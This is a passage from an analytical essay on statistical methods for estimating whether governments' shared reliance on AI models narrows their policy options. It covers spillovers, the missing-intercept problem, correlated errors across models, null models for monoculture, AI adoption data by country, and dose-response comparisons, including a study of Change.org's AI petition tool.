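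Borusyak and colleagues call it a "forbidden comparison" when a study uses an already exposed group as the comparison group. The comparison is valid only if the effect is the same for everyone and does not change over time. They also show that some common regressions produce estimates of long-run effects even when no valid comparison exists, because these regressions are built on the assumption that early and late adopters respond alike. They instead estimate a(i) and L(t) from unexposed observations only, then use these estimates to work out what the exposed units would have done without exposure. This avoids the false estimates, but once every country is exposed, there are no observations left for estimating L(t). A ministry that stops training its staff to gather evidence might not lose many options until its older officials retire, and by then there could be no unexposed country left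 to compare it with.

A government may also react before it is exposed. If it expects to depend on a provider next year, it may drop a levy on AI companies this year. Borusyak and colleagues find that if researchers allow for effects both before and after adoption, and every unit eventually adopts, the data no longer determine how the effect developed over time. Researchers usually get around this by assuming that nobody anticipates adoption, but that is hard to accept when the constraints being studied work through anticipated reactions.

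### When one country's reliance affects another

In the third row of the table, B never uses AI but still loses options because it competes with A. Statisticians call it interference, or spillover, when one unit's exposure changes another unit's outcome. The method gives an estimate of −1, only a third of AI's effect on A, and an analyst could not detect the error from the data.

Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, prove the general result that the method returns the total effect on the exposed group minus the spillover onto the comparison group, provided the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the exposure. In the example that is −3 − (−2) = −1. If competition had removed three of B's options, the result would have been zero, and if it had removed four, the result would have been +1, as though AI had widened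 A's choices. A spillover in the other direction would exaggerate the harm. If B had gained an option because firms that distrust automated regulators moved there, the result would have been −4. Infinitely many pairs of effects are consistent with any one result, so the result alone doesn't determine even the sign of either effect.

Miguel and Kremer (2004), in *Worms*, evaluated a project in Kenya that gave schoolchildren drugs against intestinal worms. Treated children spread fewer worms, so untreated children around them became healthier too. A trial that assigned the drug child by child would understate the value of treatment, because its comparison group would also have benefited. The Kenyan project instead phased the drugs in school by school. A later re-analysis corrected some errors in the study, but Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2014) point out that the re-analysis still found benefits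 to untreated pupils in the same schools and to other schools up to 3 kilometers away.

Comparing schools instead of children worked fairly well because the effect mostly did not reach distant schools. Countries are harder to separate because they compete for the same investment and their ministries read one another's reports. A group of countries that traded little with the rest of the world might serve almost as well as a distant school, but the world economy as a whole has no comparison group.

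Spillovers also mean that the effect of one country's reliance may differ from the effect of every country's. *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* (Minton and Mulligan, 2024) illustrates this with suppliers who become more productive. Suppose many farms each sell 100 tons of wheat at $10 a ton. If one farm's output rises by 10 percent, the price hardly moves and the farm earns $1,100 instead of $1,000. If all of them produce 10 percent more and people don't want much more wheat, the price might fall to $8, and each farm would earn $880. A study of the one farm would find a gain of $100 and miss the $120 loss to each farm when they all produce more.

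The same could happen with policy. The first government to automate its permits might attract investment, collect more tax and afford programs it had ruled out. Once every government had done so, none would have the advantage, and each might still be unable to go back. A perfect experiment on a single country would then show that AI widens choice, even if universal AI narrows it. Minton and Mulligan add that making the exposed group smaller doesn't solve this. It reduces the spillover onto the comparison group, but the study then provides almost no information about what happens when everyone is exposed.

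### The missing intercept

Macroeconomists call this loss of the common effect the "missing intercept" problem. The name comes from the straight line that a regression fits to data. Comparing regions gives the slope of the line, which is the extra change in output where government spending rises more. Something that affects all regions at once moves the whole line up or down, and the comparison can't measure that change in the intercept.

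*Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) gives the example of national spending that rises more in Virginia than in Wisconsin. The difference between the two states' output shows the local effect of the extra spending. But if the central bank responds by raising interest rates, people in both states consume less, and the comparison misses this effect because both states face the same rate. In the paper's simple model, an extra dollar spent in one state raises output there by a dollar, while an extra dollar of spending nationwide raises national output by less.

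Benjamin Moll's lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates* reduce the problem to two effects. For AI, these are the effect of a country's own reliance and the effect of average reliance across the world. Suppose full reliance at home removes one policy option, and full reliance everywhere removes another two through competition. Under universal adoption, each country then loses three options. But countries with different levels of reliance all face the same world average, so comparing them reveals only the one option lost through their own reliance. Scaling that figure up to the whole world would underestimate the loss by two thirds.

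Moll's most extreme case has the opposite result. Output stays the same in regions where the government spends a lot and falls in regions where it spends little. Comparing them suggests that spending raises output, when it only lowered output in the low-spending regions.

Research on AI and jobs already relies on relative measures of this kind. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. That figure would be the same if AI had also reduced hiring of young people by the same proportion in every occupation.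 If some young people who would have become programmers took less exposed jobs instead, AI helped the comparison group grow, and the figure overstates the loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

They also look at total employment and find no sign of widespread job losses. A falling total would have been a warning even without a comparison group, so totals are worth tracking as well as gaps between groups. But a steady total is only weak reassurance, because employment might have grown faster without AI.

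Economists have ways to recover the missing intercept, but all of them need extra assumptions. Matthes and colleagues combine regional comparisons with the history of the national economy, assuming that a few underlying shocks explain most of the changes that regions share. They learned rather little about the nationwide effect of government spending from yearly state data, but with quarterly county data they found that rising stock prices had a large effect on employment and wages across the country. Their approach requires some regions to be more exposed than others, so it would fail if AI reliance were uniform.

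Wolf (2020), in *The Missing Intercept*, sets out conditions under which a rise in consumer demand affects the economy exactly as a rise in government purchases does. Where they hold, researchers can use the record of past government purchases to estimate the shared effect that comparison misses. Doing the same for policy choice would require an earlier shock that constrained governments as AI does, and it isn't obvious what that would be. Moll suspects that there is no general solution and that each problem will need its own.

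Ignoring a shared influence can also distort what researchers conclude about the people they study. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco, 2018) considers households that decide how much to put into a risky investment. Part of the risk falls on all households at once, so data from a single year contain no information about how large it is. A researcher who leaves out this shared risk sees people avoiding what looks like a fairly safe investment and concludes that they are timid. In one of the paper's simulations, the estimated aversion to risk was five to six times its true value. Someone who saw governments everywhere avoiding bold policies might likewise conclude that politicians had become timid, when they were reacting sensibly to a shared constraint.

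### Why adding countries does not help

Collecting more data can make an estimate of a relative effect more precise, but for a common effect, the kind of data matters. *When Does N Buy Precision?* (Ablay, Xu and Wang, November 2026) shows this for firms' responses to shocks that reach all of them, such as a change in interest rates. Each shock happens once per period, however many firms there are, so adding a firm gives the researcher another observation of the same shock rather than a new shock.

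If researchers include a separate term for each period, such as L(t), they cannot estimate the common effect at all. If they leave it out, the error in the common effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of periods. The error in a relative effect, meaning a difference between firms, can shrink with the square root of firms times periods, provided the researchers have the right model of how effects develop over time. At these rates, a study of 50 countries over 10 years could halve the error in the relative effect by adding 150 countries, but this would not reduce the error in the common effect. Halving that error would require 40 years of data.

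Suppose that in a single year each country's count of options typically differs from its usual level by two for reasons specific to that country, and that all the counts shift together by one for shared reasons. Averaging over 4 countries reduces the country-specific part to one option, and averaging over 100 reduces it to 0.2, but the shared part stays at one option because it affects every country. The average is therefore typically off by about 1.4 options with 4 countries, 1.02 with 100, and 1.01 with every country in the world.

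More years of data help, but the effect of AI reliance is harder to detect than the effect of interest rates. Central banks change rates repeatedly, so every decade brings new shocks to learn from, whereas the world may come to rely on AI only once. In that case, researchers can only compare the average before with the average after, assuming that other shared influences fluctuate without a lasting trend. If those influences drift in one direction, as rising public debt might, the drift will look like an effect of AI.

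Even without drift, waiting for more data can reduce the error only so far. If a shared disturbance moves every country's count by about one option in a typical year, independently of other years, and counts come from very many countries, comparing ten years before AI with ten years after would measure the common effect with a typical error of about 0.45 options. Forty years after would reduce the error to 0.35, but more waiting could not bring it below 0.32, because the average before AI would still rest on only ten years. Reducing it further would require older records or a later period in which governments relied on AI less.

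## How much variation in reliance remains

All these difficulties are worst when every government relies on AI to the same degree, which is not yet the case. In 2026 the share of people who used AI was more than five times as high in some countries as in others, and governments probably differ too. But countries that use AI to different degrees may still get similar advice from it, and researchers have found it hard to measure how much one model's answers differ from another's.

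### Use by country

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during a given period. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share for the first quarter of 2026 at 17.8 percent worldwide, 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3 percent in the United States. Second-quarter figures followed in September. Those in the last column below come from two news reports, an RYT9 article (2026) in Thailand and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) in China.

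| Share of people aged 15 to 64 who used AI | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

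The gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and the poorer countries, grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 points a year later, but it may not last. The northern share was 1.75 times the southern one at the start of that year and 1.78 times at the end, so both were growing at nearly the same rate. If two countries follow the same path from few users to nearly all, with one a few years behind the other, their shares might be 20 and 10 percent at first, then 60 and 40 percent, and eventually 95 and 89 percent. The gap between them would grow from 10 points to 20 before shrinking to 6.

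Some causes of the differences are already weakening. Microsoft attributes much of the recent growth in Asia to models that work better in local languages. In South Korea, for example, use rose by about five points in late 2025 after OpenAI released a model with much better Korean. Other causes will take longer to change. Only about 66 percent of people in the Global South have internet access, compared with 90 percent in the Global North. A country with poor internet access probably also has fewer economists in its ministries and less money to spend, which makes it a weak comparison for a rich one.

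The estimates are rough. Microsoft starts from anonymous usage data on its own products and adjusts for differences in devices, operating systems, internet access and population. It gives countries with too little data the average for their region, according to the notes in Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values, and a researcher who took them at face value would mistake missing data for uniform use. Our World in Data also reports thin coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. That is unfortunate, because countries outside the reach of American providers are among those a researcher would most want to compare with the rest.

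### Use by governments

Even perfect figures on the public's use of AI would be a poor guide to how much governments rely on it. A student who asks a chatbot one question in three months counts the same as an official who drafts with it every day. Ireland ranked fourth in the world in the first quarter, with 48.4 percent of working-age people using AI, yet Irish departments forbid civil servants from generating answers to parliamentary questions with it. Conversely, a government whose citizens rarely use chatbots might run its whole tax office on one provider's model.

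Use is also different from reliance. An official may consult a model every morning but manage well without it, while a benefits office may run on a model that staff don't notice and couldn't replace within a year. A good measure of reliance would record which public services would stop if a model disappeared and how long it would take to replace. That would suit a study of whether governments fear losing access. A study of similar advice would need to measure how often officials see a model's list of options before they write their own. This could happen often even in a ministry that could stop using AI immediately without difficulty.

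Some direct measures of government use exist, but they are crude. The Inter-Parliamentary Union found that about 88 percent of parliaments use AI, but this figure doesn't distinguish parliaments that use it to transcribe speeches from those that use it to draft bills. Atkinson and O'Bryan's detector of AI-written text does measure the amount of use, which varied between offices of the same government as well as between the United States and China. If this variation is real, comparing ministries may be more useful than comparing countries.

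Public agreements with AI companies provide another rough measure. In the Stanford University policy brief *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) counted 18 projects under way in June 2026 through OpenAI for Countries, a program of partnerships with governments. Six were only about education. A government that signs such an agreement may get tutoring software for its schools without changing how it writes its budget.

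### Providers and sovereign AI

Countries can also differ in whose AI they rely on. Many governments want to depend less on foreign suppliers, a goal usually called AI sovereignty. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats it as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI, since almost no country could produce everything it needs. Brause and Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* rates 12 countries and blocs on their control of energy, computing capacity, chips, data, models and critical minerals. It rates only the United States and China as fully sovereign. It rates South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as partly sovereign, and Singapore is among those it rates as largely dependent.

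These ratings don't follow the adoption figures. Singapore has about twice the American share of AI users but depends far more on foreign suppliers. A study that ranked countries by use alone would put Singapore and the Emirates at the top, even though the Emirates has more control over its supply and so may be less vulnerable if a provider leaves.

Meinhardt and colleagues examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as sovereignty, and concluded that these offerings "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the sellers. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, has helped set up "AI factories", or ready-made data centers for AI, in at least 25 countries. A country that buys one can keep its data within its borders and have a local telephone company run the center. But switching to another chipmaker later would mean rewriting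 a lot of software, and the country would still be subject to American export controls, which have already delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, offer customers several degrees of separation from the provider. In the mildest form, the American company still runs the service, but the customer holds the encryption keys, so the company cannot read the data. In France, two local firms go further by running clouds themselves with Google's or Microsoft's technology, which is meant to put the data beyond the reach of American legal requests. The most separate clouds sit in a government's own secure building and have no connection to the company's network. They should keep working if the company or its home government cuts off service, though Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how separate some of these systems are.

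All of this bears on the fear of losing access, but very little of it affects how similar countries' advice is. A French official who asks an American model how to lower rents will get the same list of options whether the model runs in Paris or Virginia. OpenAI's program adapts its models to local languages and needs, but partner countries can't inspect or change the underlying model. So two countries that a survey classifies as having sovereign AI could be getting identical advice from the same provider.

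The agreements don't guarantee access either. OpenAI shelved its planned data center in Britain on its own initiative, which Meinhardt and colleagues describe as a sharp blow to the country's hopes for sovereign AI. So a provider can leave, though there is no sign that Britain had changed any policy to keep OpenAI.

Many national models share parts with everyone else's, so they may add less variety than they seem to. According to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, Indonesia is building its Sahabat-AI model with help from Google Cloud, Nvidia, the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Indian company Sarvam trains its own models on mostly Indian data, but the Indian government's platforms still run on Amazon's cloud. India's AI advice may therefore be more independent than the infrastructure that delivers it.

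Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. The developer can't take back a copy that a ministry already has. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend such models because they widen a government's choice of supplier. But an open-weight model can still leave out the same policies as a closed one, and a ministry that wants the next version has to wait for the developer to release it.

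### What two supplier blocs could show

The American government has a strategy to export the "full stack" of AI, from chips and cloud services to models, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. If China successfully did the same, most governments might end up in one of two supplier blocs. Researchers could then compare the blocs, but both would be exposed to AI, so researchers still couldn't tell what governments would do without it.

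Suppose ministries in both blocs start by estimating the costs of ten policy options. Ten years later, ministries using American models do this for six options and those using Chinese models for five. If nothing else differed between the blocs, Chinese models removed one more option than American models did. But this comparison doesn't show how many options each kind of model removed. American models might have removed three and Chinese models four, with other causes removing one in each bloc. Or American models might have removed none and Chinese models one, with other causes removing four in each bloc. The comparison also misses any option that both kinds of model leave out.

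Comparing blocs would be much more informative about measures that only one bloc's suppliers object to. For example, governments with American providers might stop considering a levy on American AI companies but still consider a ban on Chinese-made cameras, while governments with Chinese providers do the opposite. Rising debt or a world recession would not produce that pattern. For each measure, the bloc whose suppliers don't object serves as the comparison group for the other, even though every country uses AI.

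An alliance could also produce the same pattern. A country that depends on the American military may avoid taxing American companies whichever AI models it uses, and may have chosen its models because of the alliance. Adding more members of the same bloc would not separate the two explanations. A country that changed AI suppliers while keeping its allies would help more, especially if the policies it considered changed soon afterward.

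Countries may not divide so neatly by supplier. Indonesia's model draws on both American and Chinese technology. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which grew out of a June 2026 workshop, describes middle powers as becoming suppliers as well as customers. The EU announced measures in June to reduce reliance on American technology companies, and CIO Dive reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have responded by expanding their sovereignty offerings in Europe. More suppliers would mean more groups to compare, but each group would be smaller and the boundaries between them harder to draw.

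### Whether different models are different exposures

Whether two countries with different models have different exposures depends on the effect researchers are looking for. If governments fear losing access, the provider matters, so two models with identical answers count as separate exposures when different companies control them. If competition between states removes options, the choice of model hardly matters, because any good model speeds up a permit office. If similar advice narrows policy, exposures depend on whether the models' answers differ.

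The studies already described found both similarities and differences between models. Peter and colleagues found that several families of models neglected some of the same policies, while Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán found that Claude gave Spanish pensions more than three times the share that GPT-4o did. Neither study tested very many models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350, using records of their answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions.

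One study looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two accurate models will agree on most right answers, so agreement on wrong ones is better evidence that they behave alike. In one set of 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, and pairs picked the same one 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they erred at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten possible answers, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

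Models from the same company agreed more, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them with different designs. In the smaller set, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Governments generally want the most accurate models they can afford, so two governments that buy the best American and the best Chinese model may get less variety than two that buy mediocre ones. The models in the study are now old, and if the pattern has continued, today's models share even more of their errors.

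Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank résumés, about 20 percent got none. Countries could overlook a policy in the same way. If 20 ministries each had an independent one-in-four chance of listing an empty-homes tax, at least one would almost certainly list it. But if their models tended to miss the same policies, all 20 could easily leave it out.

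One likely source of shared errors is shared data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study programs that learn to sort cases into two classes, a much simpler task than writing policy. They distinguish errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by the data. Training the same program again can fix the first kind but can't reliably fix the second. If one case in a thousand belongs to some unusual group, a training set of 1,000 cases has about a 37 percent chance of containing none of them, and every program that learns from that set may then fail on the whole group. With 5,000 cases, the chance falls below 1 percent. A policy that only a few small towns have tried could be missing from many models for a similar reason, in which case a ministry would gain little by asking three of them.

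### Choosing what independence looks like

Some of the applicants whom every firm rejected in the simulation were probably unsuitable for the job, and sensible recruiters working independently would have rejected them too. Before researchers can call agreement a monoculture, they have to assume how much agreement independent models would show. Statisticians call this assumption a null model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of null model can determine the result.

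The simplest null model considers only how accurate each model is. If one model is right with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, and they are independent, they are both right or both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If two models are each right 80 percent of the time, the simple null model predicts that they agree 68 percent of the time (64 percent both right plus 4 percent both wrong). Now suppose that both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each gets 60 percent of the hard half right. Each is still right 80 percent of the time overall. If they are independent on the hard questions, they agree on 52 percent of those and on all the easy ones, which is 76 percent overall. Under the simple null model, the extra 8 points would count as evidence of monoculture, even though they come entirely from some questions being easier than others.

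Jo and colleagues accounted for this with item response theory, which test designers use to score exams. In their version, the probability that model *j* gets question *i* right is Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ), where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. They estimate these numbers from the models' answers, then compare each answer with its predicted probability. A model that had a 90 percent chance of being right but was wrong did 0.9 worse than predicted. If two models tend to do better or worse than predicted on the same questions, they agree more than the null model can explain.

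Jo and colleagues tried this on two collections of test results that overlap with those of Kim and colleagues. One has 72 models, including well-known commercial ones, and the other has 451 models, mostly open-weight. When they assumed that all questions were equally hard, they found strong correlations between models, as earlier studies had. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations were much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this evidence alone, much of the apparent monoculture arose only because the same questions were hard for different models.

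Their second experiment suggests a less comforting explanation. They again used the version with varying difficulty, but only on OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their design and training. These models appeared uncorrelated. As the researchers added models from other companies, a correlation between the OpenAI models emerged, although the OpenAI models' answers had not changed.

This happened because estimated difficulty depends on which models take the test. The table below gives an invented example with three models from company X and three from company Y.

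| Question | X's models | Y's models | Difficulty judged from X alone | Difficulty judged from all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All wrong | All right | Very hard | Medium |
| Second | All right | All wrong | Very easy | Medium |

A researcher who has only X's models concludes that the first question is very hard and the second very easy. Those difficulties fully explain why X's models agree, so the researcher sees no sign of a monoculture. Adding Y's models shows that both questions are of medium difficulty. X's three models would then be unlikely to all fail the first and all pass the second by chance, so a shared design is the likely reason.

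Jo and colleagues repeated the experiment with simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of them used the same method, called a random forest. When the researchers studied only the forests, they seemed uncorrelated. The correlation between them appeared as the researchers added programs that used other methods and, finally, 25 artificial ones designed to make independent errors.

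A monoculture is therefore hardest to measure where it is most complete. In a comparison of countries, a loss of three options to AI in every country looks like an effect of the year, and the shared yearly term, L(t), absorbs it. Question difficulty plays the same role here, because an answer that every model misses looks like a hard one to find. If no model lists an empty-homes tax among ways to lower rents, for example, a researcher may reasonably conclude that the tax is an obscure idea. The researcher would need a model or person that does list it to see that the others might have done so.

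The problem worsens gradually as variety declines. Jo and colleagues define a measure of how varied the models and questions are, and prove that the possible error in estimating difficulty and ability grows as that measure shrinks. Under their assumptions, cutting variety to a quarter doubles the bound on the error. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can account for any pattern of agreement. So when a study finds no excess agreement, the models may be independent, they may be too alike for the test to work, or the null model may have been flexible enough to account for the excess.

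Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers choose several null models for theoretical reasons before looking at the results, and investigate when the answers differ. When they investigated the larger collection, they found that its models fell into two clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. The clusters seemed to match who built the models and what they built them from, which they take as evidence of some monoculture. The smaller collection had too little variety for them to reach a conclusion.

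In a study of policy advice, it would make sense for the null model to account for illegal or absurdly expensive options, since independent advisers would leave those out too. It should not account for models having learned from the same text, because that is one of the causes the study is meant to detect. In practice the two effects are hard to separate, and Jo and colleagues say it remains unclear what null model would suit free-form text, which is what a ministry gets when it asks for options. Researchers could instead use people as the baseline, such as human forecasters or officials who work without AI, but they would then have to decide which people to use and how varied their answers should be.

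## Comparing heavier and lighter users of AI

Even if every government relies on AI, some will probably rely on it more than others, and researchers can compare them. Economists already do this with policies that reach everyone. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) gives the example of David Card's study of an increase in the American federal minimum wage. The increase applied in every state but mattered more where a larger share of teenagers earned less than the new minimum, so Card compared changes in teenage employment between states where this share was high and states where it was low. This is called a dose-response comparison, and for AI the dose is a government's exposure to it.

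Take countries A and B again, where full reliance on AI removes three policy options and other causes remove one. This time both use AI, but A has an exposure of 1.0 and B has an exposure of 0.8. If AI's effect is proportional to exposure, it removes 3 options in A and 2.4 in B. (Fractions of an option make sense as averages over several years.)

| | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
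| Options lost to AI | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Options lost to other causes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total loss | 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

A researcher knows only the exposures and the total losses. Dividing the 0.6 gap in losses by the 0.2 gap in exposure gives 3, the correct effect of full reliance.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies mistakes. If a counting error of 0.5 raised the measured gap in losses to 1.1, the estimate would be 5.5 options instead of 3, an error of 2.5. If B's exposure were 0.2, the same counting error would change the estimate by only about 0.6. The estimate would also double to 6 if a survey put B's exposure at 0.9 instead of 0.8.

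Averaging over a hundred pairs of countries with independent counting errors would reduce the typical error from 2.5 to 0.25, but the estimate could still be wrong if the effect isn't proportional to exposure. Similar advice might have its full effect as soon as officials let a model write their first list of options. If the effect were already complete at an exposure of 0.5, A and B would each lose three options to AI and one to other causes, so the gap between them and the estimate would both be zero. Fear of losing access might instead have no effect until a government can no longer manage without AI. If A had reached that point and B had not, A would lose three options to AI and B none. The estimate would then be 15 options, more than A's ministry had to begin with.

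### Why unequal exposure needs a stronger assumption

Difference-in-differences usually assumes parallel trends, meaning that the groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had used AI. When both groups use it, this assumption is enough to show that AI removed 0.6 more options in A than in B, but not how many it removed in either.

*Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* (Shahn and Hatfield, 2025) illustrates this with an earlier study that compared childhood vaccination in countries with high and low levels of universal health coverage, before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The study concluded that high coverage had prevented a 1.14 percent reduction in vaccination. Because the pandemic reached both groups, the comparison can show how much its effects differed between them, but not how much it reduced vaccination in either group.

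Attributing the 0.6 options to A's heavier use of AI requires a further assumption, which Callaway and colleagues call strong parallel trends. The countries at each level of exposure must have changed as much as all countries would have, on average, at that level. In the example, B's change must match the change A would have had at an exposure of 0.8.

Suppose B has more economists who notice what a model leaves out, so B would lose only two options under full reliance. At an exposure of 0.8, B loses 1.6 options to AI, and its gap from A grows to 1.4. A's extra exposure accounts for 0.6 of that gap. The other 0.8 arises because A would have lost 2.4 options at B's level of exposure, compared with B's 1.6. Callaway and colleagues call this part selection bias. Dividing the gap of 1.4 by the 0.2 difference in exposure gives an estimate of 7 options, more than twice the true effect of full reliance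 in either country.

If B were instead more vulnerable and lost four options at full reliance, it would lose 3.2 at an exposure of 0.8. The estimate would then be −1, as though AI had added an option.

The estimates are so far off because, with these two exposures, the calculation gives five times A's effect minus four times B's. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers* (de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues, 2025) contains a general version of this result. In the standard regression, the weight on a unit with exposure *d* is proportional to *d* × (*d* − average exposure), so every unit with below-average exposure gets a negative weight. Because the weights add up to one, this doesn't distort the estimate if full reliance has the same effect everywhere. If the effect varies, the estimate can fall outside the range of the true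 effects.

Governments choose how much to use AI, so their responses to it probably differ. A ministry with confident, experienced staff may adopt AI quickly and lose few options, while a ministry that fears becoming dependent may hold back because it would lose more. The usual evidence for parallel trends, that groups moved together before the exposure began, doesn't show how each country would respond to an exposure of 0.8, because every country's exposure was zero in those years.

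In a 2025 revision of their paper, Callaway and colleagues re-examined a 1983 reform of Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. The reform ended a subsidy for hospitals' labor costs, and hospitals with more Medicare patients lost more money. About 15 percent of hospitals lost nothing because they treated other groups, such as children. Callaway and colleagues used those hospitals as the comparison group and found that the reform raised the ratio of capital to labor by about 18 percent.

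When Callaway and colleagues looked at how the effect changed with the dose, hospitals seemed to respond strongly to small losses of subsidy, but at most levels a slightly larger loss appeared to lower the ratio. They took this odd pattern as a reason to doubt strong parallel trends, the economic theory behind the study, or both. If every hospital had treated Medicare patients, researchers would have had only these results.

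### A staggered rollout on Change.org

Researchers can learn from even a short delay between early and late adopters. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used such a delay on the petition website Change.org. In 2023 the site introduced a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on October 2, and Australians got it eleven weeks later.

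The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. Their main comparison used 237,020 petitions from the 65 weeks before the site began testing the tool and 42,111 from the eleven weeks when only Australia lacked it. They left out the 26 weeks of testing because they didn't know which users had access. Before the tests, petitions in Australia had followed trends similar to those in the other three countries. The researchers estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions posted by people who had access to it.

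Access made the median petition about 54 words longer, an increase of 49 percent, and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike. Corpus and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair from −1 to 1, and access raised the average score from 0.24 to about 0.30.

Independent raters rated the petitions produced with access to the tool as better written and more persuasive, but these petitions did no better with the public. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance, and the share that reached ten signatures did not improve. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have lacked substance, that readers may have suspected AI use, or that people who put less work into a petition may have done less to promote it.

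Among people who wrote more than one petition, those who gained access to the tool between their first and second had 25 percent lower odds of receiving a comment on the second than on the first. But the odds fell at least as much for people who had the tool both times, so this decline is weak evidence against the tool.

The increase in similarity is the result most relevant to policy choice. It shows that a shared tool can make political writing more uniform within weeks, at least when the tool uses one model and one set of instructions. People may still have demanded as many kinds of change as before, because petitions for different things can use similar language. Relying on a single comparison country is also risky, since anything that affected only Australian petitions that autumn would distort the results, but an analysis that added New Zealand and India gave consistent estimates.

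The study measures only the effect of the site's own tool. People in all four countries could already use ChatGPT, so the comparison removes any effect ChatGPT had on petitions in all of them alike. The comparison also had to end in December 2023, when Australians got the tool. By early 2026, some visitors to the home page no longer had the choice of starting a petition without AI.

Governments could adopt AI years apart instead of weeks apart, which would leave time for slower effects to appear but make them harder to interpret. Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *State policy heterogeneity analyses*, point out that when American states adopt a policy at different times, its effect may depend both on the year and on how long the policy has been in force. Suppose a ministry adopts AI in 2025 and loses a policy option in 2028. Three years of dependence may have caused the loss,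 or the models of 2028 may be more persuasive. If another ministry adopted AI in 2028 and lost an option immediately, that would suggest that the newer models were the cause, but this ministry might also be more vulnerable than the first.

A study that starts late may have no comparison group. If ministries already use AI to different degrees when researchers begin counting, only those whose exposure then stays the same can serve as the comparison group, according to *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020). Researchers might still divide the difference in losses between two groups of ministries by the difference in how much their exposure grew. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) shows that this works only if the effect on ministries already exposed stays constant over time and, where exposure grows in both groups, newly exposed ministries respond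 the same way in each. A constant effect is hard to assume for AI because providers keep replacing their models.

### Comparing offices within one country

Some of these assumptions are easier to accept within a single country. Its municipalities share a constitution, a national debt and trade treaties, so causes unrelated to AI are more likely to affect them equally. A large country also has thousands of municipalities, far more than there are countries.

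Cities that use AI still differ in what they do with it. Rubinstein and colleagues warn against treating different versions of a policy as one. For example, many American states run databases to track prescriptions of opioids and other controlled drugs. Some require doctors to check the database before prescribing, while others only require them to register. A study that records only whether a state has a database combines these two policies. A study of cities that "use AI" might likewise combine some that transcribe meetings with it and others that draft ordinances. If drafting removed two policy options and transcription removed none, a sample split evenly between the two uses would show an average loss of one option, which no city had experienced.

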